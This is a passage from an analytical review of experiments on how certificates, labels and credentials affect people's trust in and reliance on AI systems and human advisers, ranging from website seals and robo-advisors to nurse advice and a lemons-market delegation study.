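Another candidate is the possible ceiling that Tausch and colleagues mention, known as the "trust tipping point". The idea comes from research on website seals. In *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) ran an online experiment with 240 people to find out why such seals sometimes fail. A seal made a website seem more trustworthy only if the site's trustworthiness without it was below a certain level. Above that level, a seal made no significant difference.

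Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, found the same pattern in an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. Certifications also did not make people more likely to register on a site that was already above the tipping point. The proposed explanation is that people avoid mental effort, so someone who already finds a site good enough has little reason to process another badge.

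Experiments on websites support the tipping point, and some of them measured real behaviour. For AI systems, it is still only a conjecture by Wischnewski and colleagues. If it explains why the AI studies disagree, trust should have started lower in the studies where labels raised it. The next table converts the starting levels to a common scale from 0 to 100, but the conversion is rough because the questionnaires differ.

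| System | Trust without a label | Change with a label |
|---|---|---|
| FinBot, certified | 54.0 | −2.5 |
| MyJob and MyMusic, ability | 54.5 | +13.2 |
| MyJob and MyMusic, goodwill and integrity | 45.8 | +15.7 |
| Swiss survey, high stakes | 49.4 | +9.1 |
| Swiss survey, low stakes | 66.7 | +6.6 |

A single tipping point does not fit these figures. FinBot and the UK systems started at almost the same level of trust (using the ability scores), but the label raised trust only in the UK systems. Trust in the Swiss low-stakes uses started well above FinBot's and still rose, although that study had no control group. The tipping point may differ by product, since people probably demand more from an investment adviser than from a music recommender, but this would explain the results only if researchers could predict the tipping point for each product.

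A weaker version of the idea, that labels help more when trust starts lower, has mixed support. In the Swiss survey, willingness to use AI rose with a label from 36 to 64 points for hiring but only from 75 to 80 for price comparison, though ratings that start high also have less room to rise. In the UK experiment, trust in MyJob's ability started 0.35 points below trust in MyMusic's, but the label's effect on the two differed by only 0.04 points. A proper test would describe the same AI system to some people as having a good record and to others as having a poor one, then add a label for half of each group.

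### What the label promised

The labels also made different claims. In the study by De Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a panel of experts had checked whether the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. They then answered questions about how much they trusted it, so some may have repeated what they had read. FinBot's certificate covered only standards and processes. In the experiments by Kahdan and colleagues, this was the less persuasive kind of certificate for high-risk uses.

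The word "trustworthy" may itself influence how people judge AI. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that used one word or the other. The choice of word did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, or well-intentioned. De Almeida and colleagues measured benevolence as part of trust in goodwill and integrity, where the UK sample showed its largest gain. Some of that gain may be a response to the word, because an audit cannot verify goodwill in software that screens job applications.

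The label was also probably the most informative thing participants knew about MyJob, because they read only a few sentences about it and never saw it assess an application. The bank's clients, by contrast, had already seen a portfolio when they rated their trust. A label may matter much less to people who have seen a system's work than to people who know nothing else about it, but none of these label experiments varied how much people had seen.

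## What a certificate is worth once people have seen the system perform

Someone who uses an AI system every day sees at least some of its mistakes, and so may have less need for a certificate. Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in an online experiment. Their 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable.

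The results below come from a summary of *Certified But Imperfect* that the consulting firm OwnYourAI wrote under the same title. The firm's summary of the breakfast experiment was inconsistent on one figure, so these numbers are provisional too.

Before using the system, people rated their trust at 3.53 on average if it was certified and 3.19 if it was not. They were also slightly less vigilant towards the certified system (3.67 against 3.87). Assuming the same standard deviation as in the robo-advisor experiment (about 0.9), the certificate's effect on trust was just under d = 0.4. This fits de Almeida and colleagues' finding that labels raise trust before use. Wischnewski also co-wrote the three studies in which seals made no difference, so differences between research teams alone can't explain why label studies disagree.

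After use, the certificate had no direct effect on trust or vigilance. The system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both.

### How a disappointed expectation lowers trust

The certificate still had an indirect effect through expectation violation, a mismatch between what people expected and what they got. Suppose people expect an uncertified system to identify 75 samples out of 100 correctly and a certified one 90. Both get 60 right. The uncertified system falls 15 short of expectations and the certified one 30 short, so its users are more disappointed even though they saw the same number of mistakes. If greater disappointment reduces trust more, the certified system loses more trust.

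OwnYourAI reports that when the system was unreliable, a certificate made the violation of people's expectations stronger, which in turn was associated with lower trust. But trust in the certified system started higher, so it could fall further without ending lower. If trust in both unreliable systems had ended at 2.6, for example, it would have fallen by 0.93 points for the certified system and 0.59 for the uncertified one. OwnYourAI gives no averages for trust after use, so it is unclear whether people ended up trusting an unreliable system less because it had a certificate.

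*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) examined the link between an algorithm's errors and people's trust in it when it had no certificate. For each of six applicants for a clerk's job, 218 participants read a CV, saw the algorithm's suitability score and then gave their own. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, judged against earlier ratings by six psychology students, and three were 40% too low. After each applicant, participants rated their trust in the algorithm and whether its score was one they expected.

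Accurate scores reduced expectation violation by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, and each point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. The product, about 0.45, accounts for practically all of the 0.44-point difference in trust between accurate and inaccurate scores. However, participants answered both questions together, and someone who thinks a score is wrong will probably call it both unexpected and untrustworthy. They were also asked about single scores, while a certificate raises expectations of the whole system.

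A better test would be to warn some users of a certified system that it makes mistakes, and see whether they lose less trust when it does. Some older evidence suggests they would. According to *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who saw an automated system make errors distrusted it more unless they had read why it might make them. But that explanation also led people to rely on the system when they shouldn't have.

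### Following an unreliable system when it is right

OwnYourAI also reports that, among people with the unreliable system, those who saw a certificate followed the system's correct advice more often, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding. This result uses a measure called relative AI reliance, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues (2023). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces its definition and that of a companion measure. People judge each case alone, see the AI's advice and then judge again.

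relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects ÷ all cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps ÷ all cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong

In this invented example, two people each check 20 samples for bacteria. They make the same first judgments and get the same advice, but only one of them has seen a certificate.

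| First judgment | AI's advice | Samples | Finally right, no certificate | Finally right, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 13 | 13 |

The person who saw the certificate has a relative AI reliance of 80%, compared with 40% for the other person, but a relative self-reliance of only 40%, compared with 80%. Both end up with 13 correct answers. The certificate has made the first person more willing to change their mind, whether the advice is good or bad.

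OwnYourAI describes the real result as more appropriate reliance but mentions only relative AI reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. By that definition, showing that a certificate reduces under-reliance is not enough, because it may also have increased over-reliance.

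*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that even this definition lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. The paper proposes separating how likely people are to follow the AI from how well they distinguish one case from another. In the example, the person without the certificate follows 40% of the correct advice that contradicts their first answer and 20% of the incorrect advice. With the certificate, the figures are 80% and 60%. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, so the certificate makes people follow the AI more often but doesn't improve their judgment of its advice.

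Timing may explain why people rely more on a certified system while losing more trust in it. The measure of reliance covers the whole task, including the first few samples, when the certificate's initial boost may still be strong, whereas the later trust rating comes after people have seen the errors. Comparing reliance on early and late samples could test this. Another possibility is that people stop listening to a system that keeps making mistakes, but a certificate gives them a reason to consider each new piece of advice.

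Trust ratings can miss such differences. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and conclude that these ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. This is partly because people also need to know their own limits to rely on AI well. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial meant to help people judge their own competence barely changed average trust in the AI, which was 2.996 before and 3.016 after.

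Measures of this kind suit advice that people can accept or reject one case at a time. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts such tasks with delegation, as in autonomous driving, where users must decide whether to trust the system as a whole. The bank's client is closer to delegating, because once she has handed over €50,000, she can't accept the robo-advisor's good decisions and reject its bad ones.

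### Learning the outcome or reading an explanation

Providers could also let people see how often a system is right, or explain how it reaches its answers. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared these approaches in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some received an explanation of which factors drove the AI's predictions, some learned the outcome after each couple, and others got both or neither. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus, up to $5.

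The researchers measured trust by what people did with the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 25% and the AI estimates 50%, staying at 25% gives a weight of 0, moving to 50% a weight of 1, and moving to 75% a weight of 2. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, offers the move to 75% as an example of trusting the AI too much.

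Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in each experiment. Explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four estimates was significant. Averaging the two experiments gives about 0.13 for either kind of explanation, with a 95% interval that just excludes zero. Explanations may help a little, but Ahn and colleagues found that the effect depended on how the analysis treated cases where the person and the AI nearly agreed.

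Following the AI more closely did not make people much more accurate. Feedback reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a non-significant 0.05 in the second. Feedback also made their reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the AI's rose from 3% to 7%. People who had followed the AI and done worse as a result gave its next prediction less weight, even though the AI was more accurate than they were on average.

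Neither experiment included a certificate, so they can't show whether feedback influences people more than certification does. They partly support the result of the bacteria experiment, because their participants responded to performance when they could see it.

### Quality and luck

Feedback is useful only if it reflects the adviser's quality. If an AI puts the chance of a second date at 70% and the couple never meet again, its estimate may still have been excellent, because a 70% chance means no second date three times in ten. A person who stops taking the AI's advice after one such case is reacting largely to luck.

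A sample either contains bacteria or doesn't, so users can soon tell how good a bacteria detector is by checking its answers. Suppose a system is either good, with 90% of its answers right, or poor, with 60% right. Without a certificate, the two are equally likely. Certifiers reject many poor systems, so a certified system has an 80% chance of being good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the chance that the system is good after the user has checked some answers.

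| Answers checked | No certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| 10, of which 9 were right | 91% | 97% |
| 20, of which 18 were right | 99% | over 99% |
| 10, of which 6 were right | 4% | 15% |

The certificate makes a difference of 30 percentage points at first, but less than one point once people have seen the system give 20 answers, 18 of them correct. It is therefore sensible for people to ignore a certificate once they know the system well.

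The last row is relevant to expectation violation. After the same poor record, a user who reasons this way still has slightly more confidence in the certified system than in the uncertified one. If real users have less confidence in the certified system, they must be reacting to something else, perhaps because they feel the certificate misled them. They might also have good reason to stop believing the certifier, but that should only remove the certificate's advantage.

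It takes much longer to judge quality from investment returns. An adviser might earn clients one percentage point a year more than average, while luck moves each year's return up or down by about 10 points. If luck affected each adviser separately, this one would beat an average adviser in only about 53% of years. A test with the usual 80% chance of detecting the adviser's advantage would need nearly 800 years of returns. Comparing the portfolio with similar ones removes much of the market's influence, but if 3 points of luck remained, the test would still need about 70 years. The robo-advisor's clients changed their trust sharply after learning of only five years of returns.

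### What a proof adds to experience

For people who can check a system's answers, a proof is most useful against failures too rare to show up in everyday use. But experience can reveal problems the specification doesn't cover, such as questions that confuse clients.

A proof should also change how people react to bad news. If a cautious client receives a portfolio with 60% in shares, that one case shows that the guarantee has failed, but a loss on a portfolio with 20% in shares does not. One wrong portfolio is weaker evidence that a certificate for good processes was undeserved.

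Clients can make this distinction only if they know what the bank has proved. Someone who has read only the word "proven" may see a market loss as a broken promise, and may feel more let down than the owner of a certified product because "proven" is a stronger claim than "certified". No experiment has properly tested this. The bacteria detector had a certificate rather than a proof, and the verified FinBot's label had not raised trust before participants heard about the returns.

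Many people can't judge an adviser by results. A pension saver may wait 30 years for the outcome, and someone refused a loan by an AI never finds out whether they would have repaid it. According to Lu and Yin, cited by Ahn and colleagues, people with little feedback judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. That is a poor test for someone who wants advice because they don't know the answer. For example, a client who overestimates her tolerance for risk may be most impressed by an adviser that makes the same mistake.

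Looking closely at the system's work doesn't always help either. Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' study could see the CVs but weren't told the right answers. They rated the algorithm's accuracy at 2.72 out of 5 when its scores were right and 2.51 when its scores were 40% too low. The half who also saw a chart explaining each score stayed closer to the wrong scores than the others did.

For people who can't find out how well a system performs, a proof or certificate can supply information they would never get from using it. But they will also be the last to notice if the assurance is false or out of date. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, people who never learned the outcomes did not significantly change how much weight they gave the AI from one couple to the next. If trust in a label works the same way, a label will keep its influence longest among people who can't find out whether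 the system deserves the label.

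## Human credentials as a reason to follow advice

Clients who can't judge a human adviser by results can still look at qualifications. Most of the robo-advisor users in Todd and Seay's survey called qualifications very important. But in a survey of investors by the American College of Financial Services, only 27% chose "evidence of knowledge", which includes credentials, as the top thing to look for in an adviser, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Michael Finke Sees a Bull Market in Advisor Education* (2022).

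Organisations that run such surveys often stand to gain from the results. The American College, for example, sells courses to advisers. CFP Board's *2020 Financial Planner Skills Research* found that clients of certified financial planners were more likely to recommend their adviser than clients of uncertified advisers, but the CFP Board issues that credential and commissioned the study. The clients had also chosen their own advisers, and people who seek out a certified planner may be richer or better informed than others. An experiment avoids this self-selection by randomly assigning who sees a credential.

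### What a credential adds when every adviser is human

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues ran such an experiment, reported in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (2014) and later published as *First Impressions Matter* (2018). They showed 1,274 Australians videos of actors playing two financial advisers who disagreed about four questions: whether to pay off credit card debt with an inheritance, merge several retirement accounts, spread money across many shares, and choose the index fund with the lowest fees. On each question, one adviser was right and the other wrong. Participants chose whose advice to follow. Each correct choice earned them an entry in a draw for A$50, on top of about A$4 for finishing the survey.

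In each pair, the words "Certified Financial Planner" appeared for several seconds beside one adviser's name. The two advisers also differed in age and gender, but the researchers balanced the combinations across participants so they could estimate each feature's effect separately. Both advisers were always human, so the effect of the credential was separate from any effect of having a human rather than an AI adviser.

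The table shows how each feature of the first adviser in the pair changed the share of people who chose that adviser on the first topic.

| Feature of the first adviser | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice instead of right | −62.7 |
| Older instead of younger | −6.3 |
| No credential instead of a credential | −4.5 |
| Woman instead of man | +2.7 (not significant) |

The second adviser always had the opposite features. A difference of 4.5 points therefore means that, other things being equal, about 52% of people chose the certified adviser and 48% the uncertified one. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.6 to 8.4 points. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found the same split in a follow-up with 2,003 people, *Learning and Confirmation Bias*.

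The credential had a real but small effect, and the quality of the advice mattered about 14 times as much. Many participants needed the credential little because they could recognise the right answer. In the follow-up, 88% chose correctly on credit card debt and 64% on index funds. The certified adviser's lead was 2.6 points on the two easy topics and 5 points on the two hard ones, which suggests that people rely more on a credential when they can't assess the advice.

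Agnew and colleagues expect a larger effect in real life, where good advice is harder to recognise. That seems plausible, but few clients see a certified and an uncertified adviser contradict each other side by side, and this contrast may have made the label easier to notice in the study.

### One clear answer outweighs the label

The follow-up also estimated how a client's opinion of an adviser changes. The model treats this opinion as a probability that the adviser is good. After the adviser gives clearly correct advice, the client updates it with Bayes' rule:

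new probability = λs ÷ (λs + (1 − λ)(1 − s))

- λ is the probability before the client hears the advice.
- s is the chance that a good adviser gives good advice, which the researchers set at 75%.
- 1 − s is the chance that a bad adviser does so, here 25%.

After clearly wrong advice, s and 1 − s swap places. The next table applies the published estimates to a client who generally distrusts financial advisers.

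| Adviser | Before any advice | After clearly correct advice | After clearly wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78% | 92% | 55% |
| Uncertified | 75% | 90% | 51% |

The credential gives the certified adviser a three-point lead at the start. If the uncertified adviser gets the first question right and the certified one gets it wrong, the uncertified adviser leads by 90% to 55%. The size of that lead depends on the researchers' choice of s. One clear answer still outweighs the credential with s at 60% and the same starting values, but the lead shrinks to 82% against 71%.

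Agnew and colleagues also write that certification has about twice the effect on people who are sceptical of advisers. The doubling comes from the formula that converts the credential's effect into a probability, because someone who is already 90% sure has little room to become surer. Assuming the same underlying effect for everyone reproduces the published figures, so they don't show that sceptics pay more attention to credentials.

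Advice that clients can't assess shouldn't change their opinion of the adviser. But by the model's estimate, 63% of participants counted unclear advice in favour of an adviser they already thought well of, and against one they didn't. A small early lead can therefore grow without any new evidence. In one illustration, a certified adviser starts with clearly correct advice, and the extra fee such a client would pay for that adviser rises from $176 to $214 after three pieces of unclear advice. These amounts are very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the extra fee people would pay for their preferred adviser runs from $189 to $4,639.

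In the original experiment, people also rated an adviser who was right on both easy topics and wrong on both hard ones about as trustworthy as one who was right on all four. They rated an adviser with the opposite record less trustworthy than any other except one who was always wrong. Agnew and colleagues conclude that advisers can win trust by agreeing with clients on something simple and then get away with bad advice on something complicated.

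The effect of the order of the advice is less clear, because the two advisers in this comparison also got different topics wrong. Bateman, quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice*, says the study shows "this manipulation is possible, but not that it specifically happens". Field evidence indicates that people can trust an adviser without receiving good advice. In a 2012 study by Australia's financial regulator, which Agnew and colleagues cite, more than 80% of the people who met an adviser trusted that adviser, although only 5% had received good advice by objective ratings.

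### Real credentials, invented ones and magazine rankings

A credential can help clients choose well only if they can tell a demanding one from an empty one. Before the main experiment, Agnew and colleagues had 240 people judge 11 qualifications, which the participants knew included some fakes. Participants repeatedly saw five of the qualifications and picked those a good adviser would be most and least likely to hold. Each qualification's score was its number of "most" choices minus its number of "least" choices.

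Certified Financial Planner, which the researchers describe as the gold standard in Australia, came first with a score of 305. Two invented titles, Master Financial Planner (236) and Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation (45), came second and third, ahead of real qualifications such as Certified Practising Accountant (11). The invented Password Manager Security Group did similarly well, but the people who approved of it had no warning that anything on their list might be fake.

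The main experiment used only the real Certified Financial Planner label, so it is unknown whether "Master Financial Planner" would have persuaded as many people in the videos. If it had, the 4.5 points would reflect the appeal of an official-sounding title more than respect for an examination. Agnew and colleagues note that more than 100 credentials compete in the US market and recommend that countries like the US endorse only one, with rigorous and repeated examinations.

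Clients also respond to outside recognition with real money. Gerken and Momeni report in *Third-Party Quality Certification in the Market for Financial Advice* that advisers who make the list of top advisers in *Barron's*, a US financial magazine, later manage more money and more accounts. The increase is sharp at each state's cut-off, where advisers who just make the list are probably about as good as those who just miss it, so clients seem to value the recognition itself. The effect is larger for less experienced advisers and those at smaller firms, whom clients may know less about. This is stronger evidence about delegation than a choice between two videos, although a magazine ranking isn't a professional qualification.

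### A licensed nurse against two AI systems

Comparisons between a credentialed human and a machine usually vary both whether the adviser is human and whether it has a credential. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports on a preregistered experiment by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. Their 1,502 US participants read fictional conversations in which somebody asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, or whether chest discomfort called for emergency care. The adviser was a licensed registered nurse called Nurse Dobson, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

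All three advisers gave the same advice, which came in two versions. One matched what most people expect, and the other was counterintuitive but medically accurate. Participants rated the credibility of the advice from 1 to 5.

| | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 |
| Intuitive advice, all advisers | 3.46 |
| Counterintuitive advice, all advisers | 3.12 |

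Intuitive advice gained 0.34 points on average, while the human nurse led the AI systems by 0.32 and 0.40. These averages don't support the claim in the headline of Dolan's article that the intuitiveness of the advice "matters most". Landrum says more carefully that the content of the advice mattered "as much as or more than" its source. The penalty for counterintuitive advice was larger, however, in the chest-discomfort scenario, where rejecting accurate advice could do the most harm.

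In the Australian financial videos, the right answer to an easy question was usually also the one people already believed, so they may have rewarded the adviser either for being right or for agreeing with them. The nurse experiment suggests it was for agreeing, because accurate advice lost credibility there when it surprised people.

Landrum and colleagues included no unlicensed person, so Nurse Dobson's lead could come from her licence, from being human, or from both. The AI nurse is not a fair counterpart to her either, because it had specialised training but no licence. Its ratings differed only slightly from ChatGPT's, and the difference was not significant.

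An exploratory result suggests that professional standing explains part of the human nurse's lead over the AI nurse. People sceptical of medical authority saw the two as equally competent, whereas less sceptical people thought the human much more competent. If the lead came only from being human, there would be no obvious reason for scepticism about medicine to remove it. But sceptics may differ from other people in many ways, and Landrum says the finding needs replication.

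### Linguists, students and ChatGPT

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, come closer to separating the effect of an adviser's expertise from the effect of the adviser being human. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles and estimated what percentage of each was written by a person rather than an AI model. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, another student or a university linguist, and could revise their own. A bonus of up to 2,300 yen depended on the accuracy of one randomly drawn estimate.

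The table shows the average weight of advice (0 if people ignored it, 1 if they adopted it fully).

| Adviser | Year | Participants | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 45 | 0.592 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 42 | 0.326 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 42 | 0.505 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 47 | 0.322 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 44 | 0.551 |

The linguists had far more influence than the students, even though their estimates missed the true percentage by about 31 points on average and the students' by about 28. (The linguists had no bonus for accuracy, but participants didn't know that.) The comparison is imperfect because the advice was not identical, but it suggests that an academic position can add a lot to a human adviser's influence. The difference was much larger than the one the Certified Financial Planner label made in the videos, perhaps because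 few students could judge for themselves which sentences an AI had written.

People relied on the linguists less than on ChatGPT in 2023–24, but in 2025 they relied on the linguists more. Fu and Hanaki give more weight to the 2025 comparison because both groups took part in the same year under the same procedure. They suggest that beliefs about AI detection changed over time.

Neither gap is convincing, because both are below 0.05 and the weight given to ChatGPT itself differed by almost 0.09 between the two rounds. The tests also seem to count each of a participant's 30 answers as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty. If people's average weights have a standard deviation of 0.25, a gap of 0.046 between groups this small could easily be chance, but the gap of 0.229 between linguists and students could not.

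Other studies that Fu and Hanaki cite have mixed results. Larkin and colleagues (2022) found that people changed their decisions more in response to human experts than to AI in medicine and finance, though the size of the difference depended on the context. Shekar and colleagues (2025) found that people tended to trust answers from language models more than those from human experts.

### Separating the credential from the person

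The Osaka figures show why a simple contest between a credentialed human and a machine reveals so little. In 2025, the linguists led ChatGPT by 0.046, which is the sum of two much larger differences:

linguists − ChatGPT = (linguists − students) + (students − ChatGPT)

0.046 = 0.229 − 0.183

Expertise increased a human adviser's influence by 0.229, and a human without it had 0.183 less influence than ChatGPT. Because these differences nearly cancel, comparing only the linguists with ChatGPT could suggest that neither expertise nor the kind of adviser matters. Nurse Dobson's 0.32-point lead over ChatGPT could likewise combine a large benefit from her licence with a small disadvantage from being human, or the reverse.

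To separate the effect of an assurance from the effect of the adviser being human or a machine, an experiment needs four groups: a human and a machine, each with and without an assurance. The table shows which groups each experiment included.

| Experiment | Human, credentialed | Human, no credential | Machine, assured | Machine, no assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial videos | Yes | Yes | No | No |
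| Nurse | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Osaka | Yes (linguists) | Yes (students) | No | Yes |
| Robo-advisor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None has all four, though the robo-advisor experiment lacks only the uncredentialed human. With all four groups, researchers could calculate:

difference = (credentialed human − uncredentialed human) − (assured machine − unassured machine)

Testing whether assurances work better for human advisers than for software takes a large sample, because the estimate combines four group averages instead of two and is therefore noisier. Detecting a credential effect of d = 0.2 for human advisers takes about 390 people per group. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects for human and software advisers takes about 780 per group, or more than 3,100 in total.

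Descriptions of the human and AI advisers also have to match. Fu and Hanaki argue that ordinary people are a good benchmark for AI because the comparison keeps the source of advice separate from expertise. But participants may well think that ChatGPT knows more about AI-written text than a fellow student does, and Hou and Jung's experiments suggest that such beliefs can determine which adviser people follow. Researchers could tell participants that the human and the AI had been equally accurate on the same 100 cases, then give half the participants with each adviser the same further assurance, such as that the adviser had passed a particular professional examination.

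Passing the same examination may not mean the same thing for a human adviser as for an AI. A nurse who gives dangerous advice can lose her licence, and patients may trust her partly for that reason, while a certificate for software may come with no comparable penalty. If the assurance increased trust in the human more, researchers could test whether people were responding to the examination or to the threat of punishment by telling half of the participants who is liable when each adviser is wrong.

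## Delegation when choosing a bad system costs money

Participants in the robo-advisor experiment could not lose real money by trusting the wrong adviser. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) paid 330 people for correct answers. In each of 30 rounds, participants either made a decision themselves or delegated it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad.

Participants from Prolific judged whether ten skin images showed cancer, whether to approve ten loans and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone received £2.50 plus 10 pence per correct answer, and earned £4.40 on average for about 25 minutes. People who delegated had to accept the answer of the system they picked. They then learned whether it was right, and ten new systems replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

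Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Participants knew that this number stayed the same, but not what it was. The groups also differed in what they could find out about each system:

- **No disclosure:** They saw only the systems' names.
- **Accuracy only:** They could also see how accurate each system had been in tests. Good systems always showed about 90%. A third of the bad ones did too, and the rest showed about 65%.
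- **Accuracy and data quality:** They could also see whether a system's training data was good, which identified the good systems with certainty. Only one group of 30 people, with nine bad systems, received this information. The other six groups had 50 people each.

A bad system's test score was a weak indicator of how it would perform in use, because the system had been trained on poor data. Participants who took a score of 65% at face value might have thought the system was better than their own judgment.

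### The market for lemons

The design is based on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about goods whose quality buyers can't judge, such as used cars. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

In the experiment, a correct answer earned 30 coins, worth 10 pence. A good system was therefore worth 27 coins per decision on average, and a bad one 4.5. If three systems in ten are bad and users can't tell which, a system is worth 0.7 × 27 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 20.25 coins to them. Suppose a good system costs its maker 18 coins per decision to provide. The maker can still profit. But if six systems in ten are bad, users should pay no more than 13.5 coins, and makers of good systems lose money and leave. The share of bad systems then rises and the price falls further, until only bad systems are left.

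A reliable label can keep good makers from leaving the market, because users will pay more for systems that have it. Erlei and colleagues tested whether users avoid a market full of bad systems, and whether information helps them find the good ones. They simulated the AI systems and kept the price fixed, so they did not test whether good makers leave.

### When delegating pays

Erlei and colleagues compare participants with a rational person who wants to earn as much as possible and updates beliefs with Bayes' rule. They assume that people are right 55% of the time on their own. When a system shows high accuracy, the chance that it is good is:

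P(good | high accuracy) = (1 − λ) ÷ ((1 − λ) + λβ)

- λ is the share of systems that are bad.
- β is the share of bad systems that show high accuracy anyway, here one third.
- The formula assumes that every good system shows high accuracy.

When six of the ten systems are bad, four good systems and two bad ones show high accuracy. The probability that a system showing high accuracy is good is therefore 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. Delegating to one of these six gives a correct answer ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 15% = 65% of the time. This is ten percentage points better than deciding alone, a gain of 3 coins per decision.

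Without the accuracy figures, a person must pick at random from all ten. The probability is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%, which means losing 3 coins per decision on average. The accuracy figures therefore make delegation profitable in this market, even though they don't identify every bad system.

For a person who is right 55% of the time, delegating pays if the chosen system has more than a 53% chance of being good. Without accuracy figures, this requires that fewer than 47% of the systems on the market be bad, but with accuracy figures up to 72% can be bad.

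The next table gives the same calculation for every market, together with how often people delegated.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer, no disclosure | Chance of a correct answer, accuracy shown | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

The delegation rates are based on the paper's decision counts and combine the groups with and without accuracy figures. In some markets, the expected earnings in the paper's table differ by up to 1.5 coins from those implied by these probabilities, but delegating pays in the same cases under both.

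### Too little delegation in good markets and too much in bad ones

The average person kept 40% of decisions when only three systems were bad, though they should have delegated them all. When nine were bad, they delegated a third of decisions when they should have delegated none, losing about 6 to 10 coins each time.

Showing people the accuracy figures made no significant difference to how often they delegated in any market, although groups of 50 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The figures should have mattered when there were six bad systems, because delegating was then worthwhile only for people who could see them.

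Some people had good reason to depart from the benchmark. Someone who is right 70% of the time should decide alone in the market with six bad systems, even when they can see the accuracy figures. On loans and hotel reviews, participants who were better than the AI market generally delegated less.

People without accuracy figures learned slowly from experience. Over the 30 rounds, the odds that they would delegate roughly doubled in the best market and fell by about a third in the worst, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. This is understandable in the best market, where someone who delegates half of the decisions can expect about ten correct answers out of 15 from the AI systems and eight out of 15 from their own judgment. Chance could easily hide that gap. In the worst market, the AI systems would get only about three out of 15 right, which should be much easier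 to notice.

### Better choices with the same amount of delegation

The accuracy figures did change which systems people chose. The shares of bad choices in this table are estimates from the paper's statistical model, based on the assumption that people who saw no figures chose bad systems as often as such systems appeared. That assumption was roughly correct.

| | 3 bad systems | 6 bad systems | 9 bad systems |
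|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choices, no disclosure | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Bad choices, accuracy shown | 4% | 37% | 80% |
| Bad choices if people pick any high-accuracy system | 12.5% | 33% | 75% |
| Extra correct answers per ten decisions with accuracy shown | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |

In the two worse markets, people came within about five percentage points of the best result they could expect. Erlei and colleagues put the gap at 15 points with six bad systems, but the smaller estimate fits the participants' extra earnings better. The 4% in the best market is lower than should be possible from the figures alone, and the paper does not explain why.

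The accuracy figures offset about two thirds of the earnings lost when the number of bad systems doubled, although the paper describes them as strong enough to offset the doubling. Without the figures, people earned 39 fewer coins per ten decisions when six systems were bad than when three were. People who saw the figures when six systems were bad earned 14 fewer coins than people who had no figures when three were bad.

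The group that could also see data quality earned 91 coins more per ten decisions (about three extra correct answers) than people in the same market with no information. They delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. Delegating so little cost them an average of 147 coins (about 49 pence) over the whole experiment.

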